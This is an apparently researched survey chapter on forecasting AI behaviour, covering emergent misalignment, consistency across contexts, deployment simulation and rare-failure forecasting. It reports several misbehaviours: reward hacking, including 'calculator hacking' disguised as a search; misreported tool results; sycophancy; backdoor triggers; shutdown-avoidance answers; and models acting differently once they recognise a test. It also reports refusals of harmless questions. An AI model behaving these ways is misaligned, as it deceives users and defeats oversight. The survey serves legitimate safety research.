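Evidence from inside the models supports this account. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, each a direction in that activity. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad data, then added or subtracted them while the model was running. They named the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is active mostly on the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the other strong features were related to sarcasm. References to a "bad boy persona" occasionally appeared in the misaligned o3-mini models'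 reasoning.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models, all open. Amplifying single features raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf tested whether the structure exists before any bad training. He had a model process identical replies under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking the directions of this difference throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. But blocking the directions he had found also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so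 the result does not show that the broad effect can be removed without also removing the narrow one.

A model could in principle learn to write bad code and stay the same otherwise. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) trained such a model by adding a KL penalty. Without the penalty, training favoured general misalignment, which fitted the training data better and was more robust to disturbances. A general trait was evidently easier to learn than one limited to a single subject.

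### Is there really one bad character?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a fine-tuned model misbehaves mainly on questions close to its training data. If training had simply switched the assistant to an evil character, it should misbehave on all kinds of questions. The researchers took 822 user prompts that a model could answer harmfully and used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each prompt was from the training examples. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

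Data formatted as code caused about half as much misalignment, on average, as the same content formatted as advice. The team also did not find one internal direction for misalignment that all models share. Removing the direction taken from an insecure-code model raised a bad-medical-advice model's misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%.

The correlation is probably weaker for single prompts, because the team averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the network layer that gave the best result. Their comparison with a true persona switch is also less clear than they suggest. When they instructed models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, the correlation with distance averaged almost zero but ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. In one of the four models, the instruction produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. The results count against a complete switch of character, but they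 are consistent with a milder version of the persona account, in which training changes the assistant most in situations that resemble the training data.

Different kinds of harmful training data do not all produce the same character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one Qwen model on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The versions trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice almost always picked the misaligned description. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice picked the aligned one every time, even though they also gave many harmful answers. The test cannot rule out a misaligned persona in these versions, because a deceptive one would also claim to be aligned.

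Costa and Vicente argue that harmful training also damages a model's general ability to play characters. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people, repeating each question ten times. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating in 73% of its answers, up from 19%. All four models also became much less consistent across repeated answers, although training on secure code caused most of the same drop in consistency. Further training can therefore make a model's answers less repeatable, even though post-training as a whole usually narrows its outputs.

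### Explained afterwards

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey, conducted before the original paper came out, in which experts found emergent misalignment highly surprising. The persona account makes the result look almost obvious, and its basic idea was already available. Jozdien's *[ASoT] Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior*, a 2022 blog post, described fine-tuning as evidence about what kind of world the model should simulate, and warned that nobody explicitly designs the resulting shift.

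Part of the reason is that the account is consistent with several outcomes. A person who writes insecure code may be malicious, careless or badly taught. Which of these characters fine-tuning strengthens most depends on associations the model formed over trillions of tokens of pretraining, and nobody can infer those from the fine-tuning examples. The GPT-4o episode was easier to foresee, because researchers already knew that preference tuning can encourage flattery, but OpenAI did not predict that this combination of changes would make the model excessively flattering.

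Inspecting the training data does not solve the problem. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes experiments in which models picked up another model's attitudes from its answers, even after filters had removed the obvious signs of them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that several teams have induced emergent misalignment with harmless or unrelated data. A safety screen would have little reason to reject such data.

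Looking inside the model during training is more promising. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while behavioural tests still detected no misalignment. However, the researchers had identified the feature using prompts already known to draw out the bad behaviour, and a developer facing an unknown side effect would not have those prompts. When the researchers used only the training data, the toxic persona feature and three features linked to sarcasm still ranked among the 100, out of 2.1 million, whose activation rose most, but someone would then have to work out which of the 100 mattered.

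## Does a model behave the same way when the context changes?

Testers measure a model's disposition on the prompts they try, but users then send millions of others. The measurement is more useful the more consistently the model behaves across repeated runs and across new wordings, framings, subjects and roles.

### The same prompt, twice

A model's replies to the same request usually vary even at temperature zero, a setting that always takes the most likely token and so should make them identical. According to tianpan.co's *temperature zero is not determinism* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines sent one request 1,000 times at temperature zero to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and got 80 different replies. The replies matched for about the first hundred tokens and then began to diverge.

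The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding the same eight numbers in different orders produced 102 different totals. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from a different token.

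Thinking Machines found that a server can give different outputs for the same prompt because it processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the software adds numbers. Batches are larger when the service is busy. The server would give the same output for the same set of requests, but users can't see or control the other requests. Engineers often attribute the variation to parallel processing, in which a chip's cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the calculations behind a reply don't depend on that order. Software that adds in the same order at every batch size removes the variation but is sometimes slower.

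This matters more for reproducing an experiment exactly than for predicting how a model tends to behave. Rounding changes the model's choice of token only when the top candidates are nearly tied, and two replies with different wording may still reach the same conclusion.

### New wording and new framing

On survey questions, most tuned models are more consistent than people. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares nine models with human respondents. People gave matching answers to paraphrased questions about values roughly 85% of the time. One model, Scout, did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight always did.

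Other changes had less uniform effects. Reversing the order of the answer options to a question about interest in politics lowered the share of people choosing one of the answers by about 4 percentage points. It barely changed the share for three of the models but lowered it by almost 11 points for Mistral's. Scout was more likely than people to give the same answer when a personality question was repeated word for word, but it was also more likely to contradict itself by agreeing with two opposing statements.

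Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model acts on the same estimate when a decision is presented in a different form. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model decided whether to test a patient for kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game where players try to identify a hidden enemy, and decided whether to vote someone out. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They used three prompts per case to ask how likely the event was and 13 to ask for a decision.

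Most of the decisions came in matched sets of three. One prompt told the model to act if the probability exceeded a threshold, one offered a bet, and one stated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm. If the model gives a patient a 25% chance of disease, it should order the test when the threshold is 20% or when a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. It should also accept a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not, because the average gain is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points. All three answers should change to no if the threshold rises to 33.3%, a missed case is only twice as bad as a false alarm, and the bet wins only 2 points.

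Smolin and Wilder assumed that one hidden number, z, lies behind all the answers a model gives about a case. They call z the model's latent belief, meaning its estimate of the probability. To predict decisions in unfamiliar settings they used

logit P(act) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) and τ is the threshold that the prompt states or implies. If α is 0, the model is equally likely to act or not when its estimate equals the threshold. The larger β is, the more sharply its behaviour switches around that point.

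They fitted α and β on two of the three framings and predicted decisions in the third. They did the same with domains, and finally held out a framing and a domain together. For the most capable models, the predictions had an AUC close to 1, meaning that a decision to act almost always received a higher forecast than a decision not to. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The pooled R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8, so the forecasts left 20–40% of the variation in decisions unexplained. This combination could occur if, for example, a model consistently switched at a slightly different probability from the one in the prompt.

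Weaker models were much harder to predict in new settings. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on the equivalent threshold. This difference had mostly disappeared in the strongest models.

The forecasts had a considerable advantage because they drew on the model's other answers about the same case. The experiment shows that a capable model's answers are consistent with each other, not that an outsider could predict them without asking the model anything. One question may be enough, though, because for the best models the stated probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers combined.

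Chance still affects the estimate itself. In a further test, two of the models wrote out their reasoning before giving a probability, and the researchers sampled several lines of reasoning for each case. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which line of reasoning it happened to produce. Two runs can therefore start from the same prompt, reach different estimates, and each act consistently with its own estimate.

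### New subjects

A model's caution could plausibly carry over from one subject to another. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three simulated tasks: flying a drone through hidden wind, deciding how urgently a patient needed care, and investing money. In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and chose how to act. The researchers sorted the actions into five levels, from most cautious to most aggressive, and compared actions at the same rated danger to separate a model's willingness to take risks from its ability to notice them.

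Five of the six models kept the same order of caution in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues left it out when they reported perfect agreement. Dropping a case that doesn't fit after seeing the data usually weakens a result, but chance is an unlikely explanation here. If the three orders were random, the probability that removing one model would leave the other five in perfect agreement would be less than 1 in 2,000.

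The exception is still a problem for forecasters, because Grok 4's caution with patients and money would have badly misled them about how it would fly a drone. Its inconsistency in the patient task might have been a warning. At a given level of perceived danger, Grok 4 chose its most common action only 66% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time.

Even for the other five models, only the ranking by caution carried over between tasks. How quickly a model became more careful as the danger rose, and the point at which it changed its decision, varied from task to task. Someone who knows that one model is more cautious than another with patients can reasonably expect the same with investments, but doesn't know how often either will take a particular risk.

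*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) covered many more situations, using 2,262 everyday dilemmas based on psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. Ten people chose between two courses of action in each dilemma, and each of 25 models gave advice on it 20 times in its own words. Even where people were evenly divided, a model gave its usual advice in more than 91% of runs on average. The researchers told the models to commit to one option, so the models' advice may vary more when they are free to hedge.

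It was harder to guess which option a model would favour. Even when about eight in ten people agreed, some of the leading models recommended the opposite in 15–20% of dilemmas, and small models often did little better than chance at matching the majority. In one dilemma, a user had five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking. What most people would say is therefore an imperfect guide to a model's advice, though running the same dilemma a few times would usually show what the model recommends.

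### New roles

Changing a model's assigned role can alter its behaviour considerably. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) had five models answer questions in five roles: a utilitarian, a Taoist, an empathetic assistant, a corporate assistant and a neutral one. The models then compared one another's anonymised answers against a written set of values. The comparisons produced a score for each of the 25 combinations of model and role. The role explained 79% of the variance in scores, and the underlying model 21%.

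Chang and colleagues take the 21% as evidence that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. That seems right, but the split depends heavily on which roles they chose. Roles such as a utilitarian and a Taoist are meant to differ in values. If the prompts had instead been five slightly different requests for a helpful assistant, the model would probably have accounted for much more of the variance.

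When the models had no assigned role, their ranking also depended on the source of the questions. On kindness, Grok 4 ranked fourth of five with questions from Reddit and second with prompts that volunteers had written for a chatbot, while GPT-4.1 fell from third to last. Companies that build products on these models usually write their own instructions and attract their own kinds of users, so a published ranking may not hold for their product.

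### Reliable on average, unreliable in detail

The results on framing are good, but Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that the best current models still fail unpredictably on easy questions. Their exam has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four: an original and three variants that change names, order or visual details but keep the logic. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

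The top five models were right on 96–98% of single attempts. A stricter score estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. The top five averaged 86% on this score, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%.

Some of the drop is arithmetic. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

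Errors cluster much less across the variants in a group. If Gemini 4 Carbon's errors on the four questions were independent, its expected strict score would be 77.4%, and its actual score was 80.5%. When one of the top 12 models made any mistake in a group, it usually failed on just one question and answered the other three correctly every time. A model's result on one question therefore predicts its next attempt at the same question much better than it predicts failure on a close variant.

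These failures are compatible with the high consistency that Smolin and Wilder found, partly because the two teams chose their questions differently. Smolin and Wilder took ordinary cases from existing datasets, while Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers on their exam were mistakes in reading images, while the other studies relied mainly on text.

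Rare errors also affect the scores differently. R² measures performance over all the cases together, so many good predictions can outweigh a few bad ones. On the exam's strict score, one error in a group of 16 answers fails the whole group. Claude Opus 5.5 refused only 1.6% of the time on these harmless questions, but those refusals lowered its strict score by 4.4 percentage points.

A model can also be predictable when it is wrong. If it fails a question on every run, its exam score drops, but anyone who has tried that question can predict the next failure. Some models failed by being too consistent. In 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the standard solution to a familiar puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and overlooked the detail that made this question different.

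More careful reasoning can make a model's behaviour steadier without changing what it can do. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose from 63% to 81%, although at both settings it could answer at least one question in nearly every group. Almost all of the gain came on text and symbolic tasks, and its score on vision questions rose by only 3 points.

### Many dispositions fit the same evidence

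All of these studies infer a disposition from samples of behaviour. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, objects that different dispositions can produce the same samples. A model that declines a harmful request may have learned to avoid harm, to refuse when certain words appear, or to behave well when a prompt looks like a test. All three dispositions produce the same refusals on the prompts that testers tried.

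Repeating the same kind of test doesn't show how a model will behave when the context changes. If a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 independent runs, testers can be 95% confident that its rate of misbehaviour on prompts of that kind is below about 0.1%. But the calculation doesn't cover prompts containing a trigger that was missing from all 3,000. Hidden triggers are a real danger, because researchers have built models that have them. Zare cites a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which triggered misbehaviour survived later safety training. Training against adversarial prompts could also teach a model to hide the behaviour instead of removing it.

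The objection applies to any prediction from past behaviour, including predictions about people, and it doesn't always matter in practice. If a keyword rule and a general tendency to avoid harm lead to the same reply on every prompt users send, a forecaster doesn't need to know which the model learned. Testing on held-out contexts also rules out some explanations. A rule that worked only for bets would have failed when Smolin and Wilder moved to the other framings.

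However, researchers can only hold out contexts they have thought of, and a model that behaves well whenever it appears to be under test would pass every test it recognised. Behavioural evidence alone can't easily answer the objection on this point.

Zare therefore proposes a test that also intervenes inside the model. Researchers would push the model's internal activity away from its usual state for some time, then stop and see whether its behaviour recovered in contexts that didn't repeat the original prompt or reward cue. They would compare it with a second model that behaved identically in evaluations but had learned to respond to evaluation cues. If both recovered in the same way, the test would have failed to distinguish them. The test remains a proposal, and recovery would show only that a disposition was stable, which harmful dispositions can be as much as good ones.

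### Training for consistency

Developers can also try to make behaviour more uniform across contexts. Consistency training rewards a model for giving similar outputs to related prompts, or across different ways of sampling a reply. It uses the model's own outputs, so it needs few or no human labels. In its general form, it minimises

L = average of d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))

where x is a prompt, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it or of sampling a reply, f is the model's output or internal activity, and d measures the difference.

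One version records the model's reply to a plain request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In a second prompt, the user suggests 14 and asks whether that is right. Training pushes the model to answer the second prompt as it answered the first. If the original answer was correct (7), the model learns to resist the user's mistake. A related method matches the model's internal activity on the two prompts instead of its replies. Other methods generate several replies and train the model on the one it rates most probable, or ask it to revise a draft and train it on the revision.

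The formula doesn't measure whether the shared answer is good. Suppose a method generated three replies and trained the model on the majority verdict. A tendency present in 60% of replies would win about 65% of the votes, while one present in 40% would win about 35%. Repeated rounds would push the first tendency towards 100% and the second towards 0%, whether they were good or bad.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The two methods that use paired prompts had the largest effects. The table gives the average change in the rate of each kind of bad behaviour, in percentage points.

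| Behaviour | Matching replies | Matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on misleading cues | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The other methods had smaller and less variable effects, but they also tended to reduce reward hacking and emergent misalignment and to increase sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that the direction of the effect depended on how stable each behaviour was before the training. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, which gave the training something consistent to reinforce, whereas reward hacking took many forms.

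A control experiment complicates this explanation. Training a model on its own replies, one per prompt and with no selection, also reduced reward hacking, by an average of 7 points, but did not increase sycophancy. The rise in sycophancy therefore seems to come from selecting or revising replies, while at least part of the fall in reward hacking does not depend on those steps.

The effect of consistency training also depends on the starting model. It raised sycophancy by about 20 points in the base Llama 3.1 models and had almost no net effect in the tuned ones. Earlier researchers found that the paired-prompt methods reduced sycophancy, but they started with ordinary models whose replies to the plain prompts were usually not sycophantic. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so training often copied sycophancy from one prompt to the other.

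Africa and Mani induced the bad behaviour artificially, so the size of these effects may not carry over to commercial models. As a side effect, the training also raised compliance scores on a separate benchmark of harmful requests. Scores rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average near zero to 0.11. They advise developers to address sycophancy before applying consistency training and to rerun safety tests afterwards.

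## Can developers forecast behaviour before release?

When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, none of its release tests measured flattery. Tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to look for, which is one reason they forecast poorly.

Testers also deliberately choose hard prompts. OpenAI's system cards report results on "challenging prompts", taken from real conversations in which earlier models went wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares these results with the rates in ordinary ChatGPT use. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies to 6.6% of the challenging prompts on sexual content, about 125 times its rate in ordinary use of 53 per 100,000 replies. For self-harm, the test rate was 7.2%, about 1,300 times the ordinary rate of 5.5 per 100,000. Because these ratios differ so much, no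 single conversion factor could have turned the test scores into forecasts.

Models can also often distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify where transcripts came from, it classed at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. If a model behaves differently when it detects such cues, its test results will be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

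### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to reduce all three problems with a method they call deployment simulation. Suppose a developer is about to release model X while the public is using model Y. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y and deletes everything that came after each message. X then writes the next reply.

An automated audit searches the new replies for untracked kinds of misbehaviour. The developer adds the important ones to the list of known categories and writes a fixed grading prompt for each category. Another model uses these prompts to label the replies. If 20 in 100,000 replies contain harassment, the developer forecasts the same rate after release. Once X is in public use, the same model and prompts label a sample of its real replies, and the developer compares the observed rate with the forecast.

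The method uses r(X→Y), the rate when X replies in conversations taken from Y, as its forecast of r(X), the rate in X's own deployment. X writes only the final reply, so the simulation leaves out any effect X would have had on the earlier conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four reasoning models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations whose users had allowed OpenAI to learn from their data. They left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those. They tracked 20 categories: 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine other behaviours, such as misreporting what a tool returned.

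Forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release. After the release, they improved their software and registered new forecasts before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use this second set, which nobody could have fitted to the outcomes.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

A developer deciding whether to release a model may only need to know which problems will get worse. Rates of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next in 13 cases that both methods covered. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the score stayed at zero while the real rate rose, fell and rose again by factors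 of 2.5 to 18. When smaller changes are included, the gap narrows, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

Forecast rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation arises because some behaviours are far more common than others in every release. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

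A formal comparison with that assumption gave a similar result. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better overall. Many rates hardly changed between the two models, and for those the simulation mostly added error. It was closer in only three of the nine categories where the rate changed by less than 1.5-fold, but in eight of the 11 where the change was larger. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

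| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did best on the first row, where misreporting of tool results tripled and the simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly. The overall score gives most weight to common behaviours like this one. The tie between the simulation and the old rates is weak evidence in either direction because it depends so much on single categories. Without the category of fabricated facts, the simulation would have beaten the old rates, and without misreported tool results, it would have fallen much further behind them.

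The simulation also gave better estimates than the challenging prompts in six of the nine categories where the researchers could derive a rate from both. The difference was not statistically significant for the forecasts registered before the release (p = 0.13). It was significant for the second set (p = 0.006), but only just (p = 0.047) once the researchers later corrected an error that had weakened the challenging-prompts estimates. The evidence for the simulation is therefore stronger on the direction of large changes than on exact rates.

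### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as a form of reward hacking. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

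Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers know of in ChatGPT during these releases. Their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 release found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it in advance. This is encouraging, but it is a single example of a fairly common behaviour. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. It should have caught any new misbehaviour more common than about 3 in 100,000, provided that it detects everything that occurs at least ten times.

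To find out why forecasts failed, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in conversations from its own deployment. This splits each error into two factors:

forecast / outcome = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor measures the effect of using old conversations, because only the source of the conversations changes while the model and simulation software stay the same. The second measures how faithfully the simulation reproduces ChatGPT by comparing simulated and real replies in conversations from the same deployment. The two factors can partly or fully offset each other, so a forecast can look perfect even when one factor halves a rate and the other doubles it.

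Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation didn't match ChatGPT's environment closely enough. With a perfect copy of that environment, no forecast would have been off by more than about 2.5-fold. The use of old conversations can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the calculator-hacking error, and differences in the environment explain at least a factor of eight. The researchers suspect that the main cause was that their software generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. If they are right, much of the error came from an ordinary engineering problem, but forecasts for later releases will have to confirm this.

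Behaviour rates also change while a model is in use. In a typical category, they varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. Changes in what users ask explain only part of this, because OpenAI also updates its standing instructions during a deployment. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the most recent conversations, which should be more like those after release.

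### Why tools are the hard part

A conversation without tools is easy to replay because the text is the model's entire input. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, many of which read or change files, databases and online services. Developers often cannot restore all of these to their earlier state. If they instead let an unreleased model act on live systems, the test could leak data or cause the damage they wanted to forecast.

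OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. It tested this on roughly 120,000 runs of Codex, its coding agent, by its own employees. The simulator had the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about what random guessing would give.

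When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs in this environment, its misbehaviour rates were also similar to the real ones. Forecasting a new model's behaviour is harder, because the record of the original run helps less when the model departs from the original actions, and that is when its behaviour is likely to be new. A convincing tool response could also be wrong in some detail that affects what the agent does next.

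OpenAI already uses deployment simulation to inform its release decisions. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Flaws in a simulation may affect both models similarly, so a comparison like this is probably more reliable than either model's rate alone.

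Because outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method correctly predicted the better of two models 64% of the time. That may be enough to identify a chatbot's more common problems. The WildChat results cannot show whether outsiders could use the approach to test agents.

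### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations, but a popular chatbot could still produce it regularly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate such risks from tests in which the failure never occurs.

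They start from the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that a single reply to it shows the behaviour in question. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.001 for that request. Someone who tries it once will almost certainly see a refusal and may conclude that the model is safe. But small probabilities add up over many queries. If queries 1 to n have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

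1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, this comes to 63%, even though no query is dangerous by itself.

In practice, the few most effective queries often carry most of the risk. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among n queries. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow

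log(1/Q(n)) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. They estimate both from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then calculate Q for a much larger number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect this pattern. For many distributions, the highest values behave alike, and here they fall on a straight line when −log(log(1/Q)) is plotted against log n.

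Suppose a test of 1,000 queries finds that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. If Q is the probability that one query in n exceeds, log(1/Q) falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, as n rises from 100 to 1,000. If it also falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in n, the most effective of 10,000 queries should produce a failure about once in 460 attempts, and the most effective of 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who sampled one reply to each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures.

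Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most experiments, the researchers chose one harmful sentence per substance and computed the exact probability that a model would produce it, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of replies. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 others.

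Of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of just the top ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The longest forecasts of the chance of at least one failure extrapolated from tests of 100 or 1,000 queries to deployments of 500,000.

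The method also worked without hostile users. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for ordinary assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the test had raised that probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

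The forecasts assume that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. An attacker who learns from each refusal would break this assumption, and so would users who find new uses for a more capable model. The test must also be large enough to reach the part of the distribution where the pattern holds. With only ten points to fit, one or two unusual queries can change the forecast greatly. Forecasting the probability of one exact sentence is also easier than forecasting harmful help in any wording. In a smaller experiment that searched whole replies for a keyword, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

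Williams and colleagues propose that future versions of deployment simulation replay more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correct the estimated rates for the uneven sampling. This could cover rare failures better, but it would still miss a failure that depends on a new ability or tool that no earlier conversation required.

### When a model recognises the test

Any forecast from a test also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. That assumption is less safe when the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported a rate of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. The news site Forkast has reported some later results from Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, which tests models for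 deceptive behaviour. A preliminary version of GPT-5.5 mentioned being in an alignment test in 43% of samples, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16%. Forkast gives a figure of 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The rate has clearly risen since early 2025, but not with every release.

The highest recent figure comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's figure for the model is 43%, but Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and counted only the transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice. For three earlier Claude models the share was 32–36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects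 that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model's choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

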